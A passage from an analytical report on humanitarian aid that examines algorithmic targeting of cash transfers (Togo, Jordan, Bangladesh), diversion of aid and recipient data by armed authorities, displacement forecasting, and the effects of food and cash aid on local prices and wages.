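The usual substitute is a proxy means test, which estimates what a household earns or spends from things an interviewer can check, such as the roof, the number of rooms and the number of children. At least fifty countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Newer systems replace most of the interviews with phone records or satellite images, but the steps are much the same:

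1. Interviewers visit a sample of households, often a few thousand, and measure what each one consumes. This is the training survey.
2. The designers collect features, meaning facts about those households that are cheap to obtain for everybody else too. From a phone company's records they can work out how often someone calls, how many different people they talk to, how they buy credit and how far they travel between phone masts. (A militia would find the same records useful.) From satellite images they can estimate the average wealth of each small square of land.
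3. Software looks for the formula that best predicts consumption from the features, and the designers test it on households that they held back.
4. The formula gives everyone a score. The agency sorts the scores from poorest to richest and pays people in that order until the money runs out.

The cut-off therefore comes from the budget, and a household just above it may be as hungry as one just below.

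The usual measure of failure is exclusion error, the share of people who should receive assistance but do not. If an agency has exactly as many grants as there are poor households, each poor household it misses leaves a grant for one that isn't poor. An exclusion error of 50 per cent then also means that half the grants went to households that weren't poor.

### Novissi in Togo

The best-known use of such an algorithm in an emergency was in Novissi, a cash programme that Togo's government launched in April 2020, when Covid-19 lockdowns stopped many people from working. People applied by dialling a code on any mobile phone and received about $10 every two weeks through the phone. The government had no register of poor households, so it first used the voter roll to identify and pay informal workers around the capital. Later that year it expanded the programme to the countryside with the charity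 GiveDirectly and used machine learning to choose the recipients.

The expansion covered the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (the country's smallest districts). A model trained on a telephone survey of 8,915 people ranked the phone users there, and the budget covered the 29 per cent it ranked poorest. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many of the poor this model and the alternatives would miss, and also simulates a programme for the whole country.

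| Method | Exclusion error in the 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error in a national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
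| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The phone model beat every other method that the government could have used in the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the poor. The original rule did worse than chance, because informal workers were not the country's poorest people. Nationally, paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than the phone model. A proxy means test would have worked much better, but Togo had no up-to-date household data to run one.

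The rural figures rely on a proxy for poverty that captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, because interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the share of poor people the model identified fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which erased most of its advantage over geographic rules.

Even a perfect model would have missed most of the poor. Roughly 40 per cent of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47 per cent of the poor. If these three steps were independent, the programme would have paid about 14 per cent of poor voters in the area, or 29 per cent with a model that made no mistakes. Better radio announcements or a simpler registration menu might have helped as much as better machine learning.

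Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the model treated groups differently, and found small differences by ethnicity, religion and sex. The largest imbalances came from the geographic rules. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the Togo model's accuracy also varied by region. The check by group was limited to 4,171 households whose phone numbers appeared in the companies' records, so it could not detect the exclusion of people without phones. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of women.

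### What later evaluations found

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of this research, presents Novissi as a sign that phone data can support rapid, large-scale targeting in a crisis. Two newer studies, which share some researchers with the Togo work, give reasons for caution.

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the poorest 21 per cent of local households for a grant of about $300 in Cox's Bazar, a district of Bangladesh that hosts large numbers of Rohingya refugees. A proxy means test missed 48 per cent of these households, a model using phone data missed 68 per cent, and meetings at which neighbours ranked each other missed 74 per cent. The phone model was only modestly better than random choice, which would have missed 79 per cent.

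Models that predict poverty from phone data are less accurate within a small area, partly because people there are often about equally poor. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.59 in a national sample from Togo and 0.20 among rural households in one Afghan province. Food security was harder to predict everywhere, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.17. The models are therefore weakest in a common emergency setting, where aid goes to a single district, nearly everyone is poor, and agencies need to know who will go hungry next month. They may still beat a geographic rule there, since such rules barely distinguish between neighbours.

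Phone models have a large price advantage. Once a model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing, while a proxy means test cost $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4. In the Bangladeshi programme, this saving would have raised each grant only from $229 to $236, too little to make up for the phone model's lower accuracy. In Togo, which had about the same budget but twice as many households to screen, the phone model did slightly better. If a proxy means test costs $4, a phone model as accurate as the one in Bangladesh is the better choice when the budget is below $15 per household screened. For a model as accurate as Togo's, that threshold is $51. Of 95 countries, ten spend less than $15 per household on cash assistance and 66 spend more than $51.

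These calculations compare the cost of screening with the benefit to poor households, but do not account for the anger of a group that believes the agency has passed it over.

### A poverty score in Jordan

Jordan's government launched Takaful, a national cash programme, in 2019 with World Bank support. The National Aid Fund, which runs it, selects households using a questionnaire and data from 37 government agencies, but no phone records. It first removes households that fail basic requirements, such as having a Jordanian head, and then ranks the rest using an algorithm with 57 indicators. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so most would have missed out even with a perfect ranking.

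Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, most with people who had applied for support. It describes several indicators that count the expenses of being poor as signs of wealth. High electricity use counts against a family, even though poor families often use more because they have badly insulated flats and old appliances. An old car also counts against them. Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, said "the car destroyed us" after her family lost its payments. The family needs the car to fetch water and sometimes cannot afford the diesel.

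The questionnaire also rejects applicants whose expenses far exceed their income, although many poor people live on credit and help from relatives. A café worker who earned 250 dinars ($353) a month paid 140 in rent and 320 in bills and other expenses. He had to report lower expenses to get his application through.

Another rule closely resembles what Wallace describes. The algorithm treats larger households as needier but counts only members who are Jordanian citizens. Jordanian women cannot pass citizenship to a foreign husband, or to their children with him, on the same terms as men. A woman with a foreign husband and four children can therefore count as a family of one.

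Human Rights Watch concludes that the ranking pits households against each other and fuels social tension. Its interviews show how the formula can go wrong, but not how often it does or how much tension results, because the interviewees were not a representative sample.

The National Aid Fund replied that only two things exclude a family by themselves, a car less than five years old and a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231), and that everything else only affects the ranking. It said it had limited the expenses people could report because many applicants claimed high expenses and no income. It added that people can apply at branch offices and through a vehicle that visits rural areas. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most cost-effective programmes against poverty and said it was helping to refine the algorithm. These are reasonable answers to some of the complaints,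 but neither organisation gave the share of poor households that the algorithm misses, which Human Rights Watch has asked the government to publish.

### A model that makes no mistakes

An algorithm can correctly classify every household it assesses and still treat one group much worse. Suppose that farmers and herders share a district and that each group has 500 poor households. Of these, 80 per cent of the farming households and 40 per cent of the herding households own phones. If a model has data only on phone owners and correctly identifies all the poor households among them, 400 grants go to farmers and 200 to herders.

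Every grant reaches a poor household, but the exclusion error, the share of poor households missed, is 20 per cent among the farmers and 60 per cent among the herders. An engineer who tests the model only on phone owners will find no errors in either group. The model never used ethnicity, so removing it from the data would change nothing. The overall exclusion error of 40 per cent compares well with Novissi's 53 per cent, but the herders will notice that farmers got twice as many grants.

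Finding the missing households costs much less than helping them. Suppose each group has 1,000 households and the agency has $48,000, enough for 600 grants of $80. Interviewing the 800 households without phones, at $4 a visit, would cost $3,200, or 40 grants. The visits would identify 400 more poor households, but the agency would have no money set aside for them.

| Option | Poor farming households that get a grant | Poor herding households that get a grant | Size of grant |
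|---|---|---|---|
| Phone model alone | 400 | 200 | $80 |
| Phone model and visits, money shared among all the poor | 500 | 500 | $44.80 |
| Phone model and visits, then a lottery among the poor | about 280 | about 280 | $80 |
| Same grant for every household | 500 | 500 | $24 |

The table assumes that the interviewers make no mistakes either, which is generous given the results from Bangladesh.

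*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) used data from Afghanistan to test serving households without phones first. That approach would work badly in this district. All 600 grants would go to households without phones, half of which are not poor, and herders would get about three times as many grants as farmers. The approach makes sense only where people without phones are poorer, which was not the case in Cox's Bazar.

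### Remedies and what they cost

An agency can detect the herders' problem by measuring exclusion error separately for each group, as long as it samples households rather than relying on its own data. If the true error rates are 20 and 60 per cent, a random sample of about 25 poor households from each group will usually reveal the difference. Detecting a gap of ten points takes closer to 400 from each. The auditors also have to ask people which group they belong to, and a list of the answers would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it. The auditors can reduce that risk by keeping only the totals.

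Appeals correct individual mistakes, but only for people who know they can appeal and have time to. In Kenya, WFP and its partners set up an appeals process and planned an extra food distribution in September 2025 for households that WFP had moved to a needier category. The Daily Nation quoted a refugee in Kakuma who said that many people were in the wrong category and that no corrections had come. Appeals also raise costs, because nobody appeals against a grant they should not have received, so an agency that has already promised its whole budget cannot grant many of them. When so many people appeal that the rule is probably wrong, changing it is better, as WFP partly did that October when it began giving Category 3 households $4.

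Letting the community check the list improves acceptance more than accuracy. In the Bangladesh study by Aiken and colleagues, meetings where neighbours chose the recipients cost $2.33 per household and identified fewer of the poorest families than the phone model. Combining the two methods was no more accurate than using the phone model alone. But people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the neighbours' choice fair, even though households chosen that way received about $9 and those chosen by the phone model received $300. This comparison is rough because the researchers had told people almost nothing about how the phone model worked, and the smaller payments were more recent. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Communities in Indonesia were happier with selection by neighbours, while communities in Niger were more inclined to see a proxy means test as legitimate.

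The neighbours in Bangladesh were more likely than the phone model to choose widows and widowers. They may have known about hardships that the consumption survey missed, so some of their "errors" may have been good decisions. The researchers found no sign that the neighbours excluded ethnic minorities, which is encouraging. But in a town where two sides have just fought a war, unlike Cox's Bazar, a committee drawn from one side could make things worse, and it would need members whom both sides trust.

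Paying everyone in an area avoids ranking neighbours. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards this by giving benefits to all children, old people and people with disabilities. One consultancy estimated that this would cost less than 1 per cent of national income in the first year and a little over 2 per cent by 2035. Relief agencies with shrinking budgets would have to make each grant smaller to pay everyone. By the researchers' measure of welfare, every targeting method in Togo could do more good than a tiny payment to everybody, though that measure again ignores resentment. The choice of area can also favour one group. If farmers live in the valley and herders on the plateau, paying everyone in the valley is as one-sided as any algorithm. This is probably why geographic rules produced the largest imbalances between groups in Togo.

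Whatever rule an agency picks, it has to decide how much of the rule to explain. Human Rights Watch asked Jordan to publish all 57 indicators and their weights, but the National Aid Fund refused, saying they were internal and constantly changing. Agencies have some reason to worry that people will game a rule they know. If people learned that low phone spending earned a grant, they would make fewer calls. But secrecy did not give Jordan honest data, because people learned from filling in the questionnaire to adjust their figures until it accepted them.

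A one-off grant allows more openness than a monthly payment, because the agency can publish the exact formula once the money has gone out and nobody can use it to cheat. With repeated payments, the agency can still say from the start what kinds of data it uses, give each rejected household the main reason, and report the exclusion error for each group, without helping anyone cheat. It can also rely on features that are hard to change. A family's location is harder to manipulate than its number of SIM cards, for example, because few families would move house for an $80 grant but anyone can borrow a second SIM card.

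## Diversion and political control of aid, data and forecasts

Armed groups can divert aid even when an agency chooses its recipients well. They seize food, tax it at checkpoints and resell it. Theft and legitimization often occur together, because a militia that controls a food warehouse gains standing by deciding who eats. The same groups may want the data that agencies collect about recipients.

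### What thieves need and what authorities want

In Wallace's account, a thief needs four things: knowledge, value, opportunity and impunity. Knowledge includes where the goods are, when they are there, who guards them and who will buy them afterwards. Value depends on local demand, so it rises sharply when goods run short. Opportunity means enough time and space to reach the goods and remove them, which is why a car with an empty tank is hard to steal. Impunity depends on the neighbours as well as the police.

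Wallace counts kidnapping as theft and describes a case in which neighbours kept a warlord from getting away with it. The warlord was holding a foreign aid worker for ransom. Local charities promised to pay the ransom out of their development funds, and made sure the communities due to receive those funds knew. Community leaders then went to the warlord and forced him to return the aid worker.

Legitimization is harder to prevent because it can happen without anyone breaking a law. Governing authorities regard whatever enters their area as theirs to use, and Wallace calls this a fact of power that does not make them immoral. Avoiding the authorities can also do harm, since an agency that bypasses a decent council weakens it. Wallace suggests that agencies study an authority as they would an aid programme, by asking how its choices affect dividers and connectors. An agency should also check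 whether it is letting officials hand out the goods or choose the place and time. Outsiders often get this wrong because they underestimate people who have run a district for years.

### The camps around Goma

Between April and July 1994, Rwanda's government, army and allied militias organised the murder of more than half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A Tutsi-led rebel army then defeated them, and they fled to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, taking much of the Hutu population with them. Several hundred thousand people reached the town of Goma within about a week. Cholera and dysentery killed nearly 50,000 of them in the first month.

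Agencies urgently had to feed a city-sized refugee population they did not know, and the quickest way was to work through whoever seemed to be in charge. The refugees had settled by home district, under the officials who had governed them in Rwanda, and many of those officials had helped to organise the genocide. Agencies gave the officials food in bulk to distribute. The officials exaggerated the number of people, kept the surplus, and sold it or fed their soldiers. They also taxed the wages of refugees who worked for the agencies.

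Controlling the food helped them control the refugees. They said the new government would kill anyone who went home, and militiamen attacked some who tried. The fear had some basis, because the new army did kill civilians, including many at a camp for displaced people in Kibeho in April 1995. Meanwhile, the defeated army trained in Zaire and raided Rwanda.

The UN looked for an international force to separate the armed men from the refugees, but governments would not provide the troops. Early in 1995 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid about 1,500 Zairean soldiers to police the camps instead. They reduced crime but left the old leaders in place.

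The French section of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) left Zaire in November 1994. Its leaders argued that the medical emergency was over and that aid now strengthened people who had committed genocide and wanted to resume it. The IRC also left. The Belgian and Dutch sections of MSF stayed until 1995, hoping to change the camps from within, and most other agencies stayed to the end. UNHCR pointed out that most of the refugees were women and children, and that armed men would be the last to go hungry if the food stopped.

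Both arguments were strong. The departures put little pressure on the camp leaders because other agencies took over the work. A joint withdrawal might have had more effect, but only if the agencies had been willing to let people die while the leaders held out. The best opportunity probably came earlier, when agencies could have counted the refugees and handed rations directly to families, although doing so during a cholera epidemic would have been slow and perhaps impossible.

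In late 1996 the Rwandan army and its Zairean allies attacked the camps. Hundreds of thousands of refugees walked home, while others fled west, where soldiers killed many thousands of them. The war overthrew Zaire's president the following year. Nobody can say how much of this to blame on aid, because the defeated army had also brought weapons and money and had friends in Zaire's government. The dispute over American wheat leaves open whether stolen food prolongs wars in general, but in Goma it helped the defeated government keep a population under its control.

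### How data differ from food

If the agencies in Goma had taken everyone's fingerprints, the leaders could not have invented families. But the agencies would also have created a list of who lived in each camp and where they came from. Both the exiled leaders and the Rwandan army would have wanted that list.

When a sack of rice is stolen, the agency can see that it is missing, and nobody else can use the rice once it has been eaten. A thief who copies a list of aid recipients leaves the original in place, so the agency may never notice, and it cannot get every copy back. Addresses go out of date, but fingerprints and irises change very little over a lifetime.

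The value of data is also harder to judge. An engineer can consider how useful a pipe socket would be to a bomb-maker today, but nobody knows which army will control the town in ten years or whom it will be looking for.

### Rohingya names sent to Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. In 2018 UNHCR and Bangladesh's government began to register them jointly. UNHCR collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and family details, and refugees over 12 received a "Smart Card" that they needed for food and other services. Bangladesh then sent names and other data to Myanmar so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh had sent at least 830,000 names by 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR said it played no part in drawing up the lists,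 but acknowledged that the lists from 2019 onwards included data from the joint registration.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 registered refugees, and only one remembered an official asking for permission to share data with Myanmar. That refugee agreed for fear of losing the card. Another noticed after leaving the centre that somebody had ticked "yes" on the receipt, which was in English. Only three of the 24 could read English. Later, 21 of them learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 went into hiding in other camps.

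UNHCR replied in June 2021 that staff had asked a separate question about Myanmar, confirmed each family's answer at least twice, and explained that refusal would not affect aid. It denied putting anyone at risk. Twenty-four people are a small sample, and they were recalling a conversation from years earlier. But UNHCR did not tell Human Rights Watch how many refugees had refused, which would have helped settle the argument. Its staff had also said publicly in 2018 that the registration had nothing to do with repatriation.

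The danger was foreseeable. In *The UN’s refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that biometric data could be used to force people back and would be nearly impossible to get rid of.

By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had processed 426,545 of the 828,824 names, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 people as former residents, could not verify 113,507, and accused 4,241 of involvement in what it called terrorist activities. Some of those accused had probably given their details to get food. The accusation could put them in danger if they went home.

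So far, very few refugees have returned as a result of the lists. Myanmar itself says that no one returned under the 2018 and 2019 arrangements (Reuters, *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh*, 2026). But the lists have still been useful to Myanmar's military rulers. When the junta announced in April 2025 that 180,000 refugees were eligible to return, Verma (2025), in *The Politics of Repatriation*, interpreted the offer as a performance for international legitimacy, which suggests that even a list of names can have a legitimization effect.

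On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar must allow safe and voluntary return and pay compensation, but its president has refused to carry out any requirements the government considers inappropriate, according to *Can the UN make Myanmar comply with the Rohingya genocide ruling?* (2026). The ruling strengthens UNHCR's argument that registration protects a stateless people's right to return. A record of where a family lived could also help it claim compensation. But UNHCR could keep that record itself and send a family's details to Myanmar only when the family decides to return.

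### Food and fingerprints in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement, control Yemen's capital, Sana'a. In late 2018 the World Food Programme surveyed seven distribution centres there and found that about 60 per cent of the people listed as recipients had received nothing. In 2019 it complained that Houthi leaders had repeatedly obstructed its plans to choose recipients independently and register them biometrically, and had blocked convoys.

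In June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended food aid in the city, which affected 850,000 people, but continued to feed malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. It called the suspension a last resort and offered to resume aid once the authorities agreed to the registration. Houthi officials replied that WFP's demand to control the data broke Yemeni law.

The dispute was about power as well as fraud, because whoever controls the list of recipients decides who gets food aid. Many governments would object to a foreign organisation holding their citizens' fingerprints, and the Houthis were at war with a Western-backed coalition. But an official making money from false names would have raised the same objection.

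The two sides reached an agreement that August and distributions resumed. In December 2023, however, WFP paused general food distribution in the Houthi-held north, citing a lack of money and the failure to agree on whom to serve.

The Houthis then detained 38 World Food Programme (WFP) employees, and WFP suspended its remaining work there in late August 2025. In January 2026 it decided to end the contracts of all 365 staff in the area. A UN official confirmed the decision in L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* and blamed the detentions and a shortage of funds. All UN activities in the north were still on hold in the spring, according to *WFP Yemen Country Brief #3* (2026).

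*How Houthi detentions are choking Yemen's humanitarian lifeline* (Ahmad, 2026) reports that Mohammad Al-Shami, who worked for the UN on human rights, died after more than two years in Houthi custody. The Houthis also seized the Red Sea coast in September, and *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that more than 120,000 people fled their homes. A fingerprint scanner can expose a false name, but it doesn't help against an authority that can jail the person using it.

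### What the Taliban inherited

Armies and government ministries, not aid agencies, built most of the biometric systems that fell to the Taliban in Afghanistan in August 2021. The Taliban captured some of the portable devices that American soldiers had used to scan irises and fingerprints. The old government left behind a national identity database and a payroll system with about half a million records on soldiers and police. These included the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for each recruit. The payroll system's designers wanted to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist, much as WFP wanted to remove false names in Yemen.

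The US Defense Department said in 2021 that it had taken precautions and that the data were not at risk of misuse. This could not apply to everything in Kabul's ministries, though it may be true of data on American servers. A former commander told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban took fingerprints and iris scans during a 12-day detention that November to check them against a database.

By mid-2023 the UN had recorded 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces. Nobody has established how many of the victims the Taliban identified from data, since they could also have identified people through neighbours and paper files. A 2025 review for the British government concluded that the leak of a list of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain probably added little to the danger, partly because the Taliban had inherited so much data from the old government.

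### Forecasts of who will flee

Some AI systems forecast displacement before people leave home. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) describes UNHCR's Project Jetson, which predicts displacement in Somalia from river levels, rainfall, market prices, money sent by relatives abroad and UNHCR's own records. Goat prices proved useful because families sell their animals before a long journey. Such systems have worked best for early warnings and short-term predictions. They learn from past data, so they can fail when people start to behave differently.

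A forecast that 10,000 people will reach a border district next month gives an aid agency time to bring tents and water pumps, but it also gives the government across the border time to bring soldiers. Neither needs names to act on the forecast, so removing personal data does not stop the government from using it this way.

Relief agencies already act on some forecasts. The Red Cross and Red Crescent, for example, use weather and market data to decide when to release money before a disaster. The best-documented link between forecasting and border control comes from Europe. UNHCR began monitoring social media for information about refugees' routes and plans, and the European Union's asylum agency took over that work in 2017. The agency sent regular reports to member governments and to Frontex, the EU's border agency. In 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered the asylum agency to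 stop because the monitoring had no legal basis.

Information of this kind has reached border authorities, but nobody has shown that a government closed a border because of these reports or Jetson. This would be difficult to show because governments rarely explain why they close borders, and if soldiers turn 10,000 people back, the forecast that they would arrive looks like a false alarm.

An agency can limit the risk by sharing less detail. Relief workers need to know roughly how many people will arrive and when, while a force that wants to stop those people also needs to know their route. The agency can also set a threshold in advance and tell its partners only that the forecast has crossed it and that money is available. Withholding details works less well if the government runs the camps, because it then needs the same information as the relief workers.

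### Suppliers that also serve armies

In February 2019 WFP announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American company known for analysing data for intelligence agencies, armies and immigration authorities. Palantir's software combined WFP's records on food, suppliers and transport so that planners could find cheaper ways to deliver. WFP said an early version had saved more than $30 million. Privacy and human rights groups objected in an open letter. WFP replied that Palantir would have no access to data that identified recipients and could not use WFP's data for its own purposes.

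Those terms address the worst fear, that names would leak. But delivery records are also sensitive, because they show where hungry people are and which roads are open. The timing was also unfortunate, because WFP was about to demand that the Houthis trust it with Yemenis' fingerprints, and people in a war may judge an agency by its partners without reading the contract.

Palantir took on more military and immigration work in 2025. US immigration authorities gave it a contract of about $30 million for a system to help track and deport people, and the US Army agreed terms for buying up to $10 billion of its products over ten years. General AI suppliers also moved towards military work. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is part of the IRC's assistant for teachers, won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million. Google, a partner in the UN's Disha project, dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.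 Aid agencies were still building on both companies' technology in 2026.

Nobody has documented a case in which Palantir passed WFP's data to an army. There is better evidence that a supplier can cut off a customer. After the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, he lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace some of the company's software. An agency that plans its food deliveries with one company's product should know how it would deliver food the week after losing that product. It can practise planning without the product and keep its data in a format that other software can read. It can also run a downloadable AI model on its own computers, if it can afford the engineers.

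### Does biometric registration reduce fraud?

WFP has a serious argument for biometrics, because food collected in the names of invented people does not reach hungry people. After WFP and UNHCR began checking fingerprints at food distributions in Kenya's refugee camps in 2013, fewer people collected rations, and the agencies estimated that they were saving about $1.5 million a month. A biometric recount in Uganda in 2018 found about 1.1 million refugees where the records had shown 1.4 million. These figures probably overstate the fraud, because some of the missing people may have moved away, died or been unable to reach the registration desk.

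The best evidence comes from government programmes in India, which were not in war zones. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric payment cards that the state of Andhra Pradesh introduced in random order across its subdistricts. The cards cut theft from a public works scheme by about 40 per cent, and workers received their wages faster. People without cards could still collect their money.

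The same researchers found much less benefit in the state of Jharkhand, which required fingerprint checks for subsidised grain. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and people who had not linked an identity number to their ration card lost about a tenth of their benefits. When the government later used the new records to cut deliveries to shopkeepers, theft fell sharply, but genuine recipients also got less grain.

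Biometrics can catch false and duplicate names, but they don't stop a militia from waiting outside the gate and taking a share from every family. They do the least damage when people whose fingerprints aren't recognized still get paid.

### Collecting less, deleting sooner and refusing

How much biometric data an agency has to store depends on the kind of fraud it wants to prevent. To check that a card belongs to the person presenting it, the agency only has to compare their fingerprint with one stored on the card. The International Committee of the Red Cross prefers this design because it leaves the biometric data with the recipient. But it cannot detect someone who has registered twice under different names. To find duplicates, the agency has to compare each new person with everyone already registered, which requires a central database.

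Even a central database does not always need names. In 2002, UNHCR began scanning the eyes of Afghans returning from Pakistan, to stop people from claiming the travel grant twice. It stored the iris codes without personal details. Someone who stole the database could still check whether a captured person was in it, but could not use it to get a list of families.

Setting a date for deleting data protects people against a future government only if the deletion is automatic, because staff fleeing a city, as in Kabul, have more urgent things to do. Deletion doesn't remove copies that others hold, and it can destroy records that people need later. The Rohingya, for example, may one day need proof of where they lived. An agency could delete fingerprints when a programme ends and let families keep their own signed record of residence.

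Storing data locally may offer less protection than it appears to. The government, or whoever overthrows it, can reach a server in the capital, but moving the data abroad exposes it to foreign courts and sanctions. An agency has to decide which is the greater threat to the people listed in the data, and the answer may differ between two groups in the same country.

Purpose limits, the written rules about what a recipient may do with data, work only if the recipient obeys them or has no copy to misuse. Bangladesh's Election Commission wants to use UNHCR's database to keep Rohingya off the voter roll. In June 2026 it was preparing to ask for a connection that would let it check individual records without holding the whole database, according to Risingbd's *রোহিঙ্গা তথ্য যাচাইয়ে ‘ডাটাবেজ নয়, এপিআই’ চায় ইসি*. UNHCR could log and limit queries and close the connection, which it can't do once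 a government has a copy, but a single correct answer can still harm the person it identifies.

An agency can also refuse to hand over data or to work under an authority's conditions. When WFP refused in Sana'a, 850,000 people lost food aid for two months, so an agency that refuses needs a plan for feeding people in the meantime. Recipients also need a way to refuse. If an agency asks hundreds of thousands of refugees whether it may share their details with the government that expelled them, and almost all agree, it should suspect that many did not understand the question or did not believe they could say no.

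## Effects on local markets and local institutions

Even when no aid is stolen and all of it reaches the intended people, it can hurt their neighbours by changing prices and wages, and by slowly weakening the local institutions that used to do the same work.

### How aid moves prices and wages

When an agency trucks free maize flour into a village, the families who receive it buy less flour. The local shop and miller then lose income because they sell less or have to lower their prices, though lower prices help shoppers. Wallace points out that people who lose their livelihoods look for alternatives, which in some places are violent or criminal.

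Cash, by contrast, pushes prices up. Families with more money want more eggs, but the village has the same number of hens. The price hardly moves if traders can easily bring eggs from the next town, but if the road is bad and there is only one trader, it rises until some families stop buying, likely starting with poor families who received no cash.

Agencies also compete for workers. They pay well for people who speak English, drive or keep accounts, and many of those people already work as teachers, nurses or clerks. A school that can't match the salary loses its teacher. Wallace adds that one group often gets most of the jobs or building contracts because it already spoke the right language, had better schools or owned the trucks. But if people from both sides earn money from the same trade, the new resources can strengthen a connector.

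### Three experiments with food and cash

Mexico's government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to receive monthly boxes of food, cash of similar value, or nothing. Each box held about $20 worth of packaged goods such as rice, beans, oil and canned fish, and almost nine in ten households qualified. Compared with what the villages would otherwise have consumed, the boxes supplied about the same amount of corn flour and more than eight times as much powdered milk.

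Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019), in *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers*, compared prices in village shops one to two years after the programme began. The delivered foods cost 3.7 per cent less in villages that got food boxes than in villages that got nothing. Prices were 0.2 per cent higher in villages that got cash, a difference that could easily be chance.

Nearly all of the effect came from the poorer, smaller and more remote half of the villages. There, cash added about 10 per cent to the village's income and raised food prices by 1.5 per cent, while the delivered foods were 5 per cent cheaper in box villages than in cash villages. Cunha and colleagues estimate, with a wide margin of error, that these lower prices gave shoppers an extra benefit worth 14 per cent of the aid. The lower prices hurt households that sold food.

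Limited competition probably explains why the price difference lasted for up to 22 months. The typical village had no more than four food shops, and a shop with few rivals can charge more when its customers have more to spend. Rising costs cannot explain why the difference lasted so long, because owners said they could order more from their distributors at no extra cost once higher demand looked permanent.

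A much larger injection of cash in western Kenya barely changed prices. GiveDirectly, the charity that took part in Togo's Novissi programme, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households, in three payments by mobile phone. In the peak year, the grants exceeded 15 per cent of the receiving villages' economic output. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money. Two thirds of the villages received grants in some clusters and one third in others, which let the researchers detect effects that spread between villages.

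The grants raised prices by 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when the most money was arriving. Eighteen months after the grants began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, mainly because they earned more in wages. Each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly, but the team chose the villages by lottery and filed analysis plans in advance, which limits the risk of bias.

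Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had time to spare. The typical shop or workshop had one worker, and businesses outside farming had about two customers an hour. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for grain can serve more people without raising the price.

Non-recipients fared much worse under the Philippine cash programme Pantawid Pamilya, the programme that seems to have reduced insurgent violence. In *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children*, Filmer, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used the same lottery among 130 villages to study food prices, and found that the cash made perishable foods more expensive in some markets. Among young children whose families received nothing, the share who were stunted, or too short for their age, rose by 11 percentage points, an increase of 34 per cent. The harm was still there two and a half years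 after the programme began.

The World Bank's *In Fighting Poverty, Cash Transfer Programs Should Be Wary of Negative Spillovers* (2019) reports that egg prices rose by 5 to 8 per cent on average, and by as much as 25 per cent where a large share of households qualified for cash. The price of rice, which survives a slow journey, did not change. Severe stunting fell by 40 per cent among recipients' own children.

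An eleven-point increase in stunting is large for a modest rise in egg prices, and the true figure may be lower. The evidence for the price rises is stronger, because national spending surveys showed them again as the programme expanded. The harm was also greater in more remote villages and where the cash was larger relative to village income, as one would expect if food prices caused it. An agency that monitored only violence would have missed this harm.

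### Why neighbours gained in Kenya and lost in the Philippines

The amount of money does not explain the difference. In a village with typical coverage, the Philippine programme raised local income by 15 per cent, according to *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Nonbeneficiary Children*, an earlier version of the study. That is close to the Kenyan figure.

The two cases probably differ because of how easily supply could grow. The Kenyan villages were in a crowded district on the main road from the port of Mombasa to Uganda, with many small sellers who had spare time. The worst-affected Philippine villages were remote, and fresh food spoils on the way there. According to the World Bank, only about 4 per cent of Philippine households live in such places.

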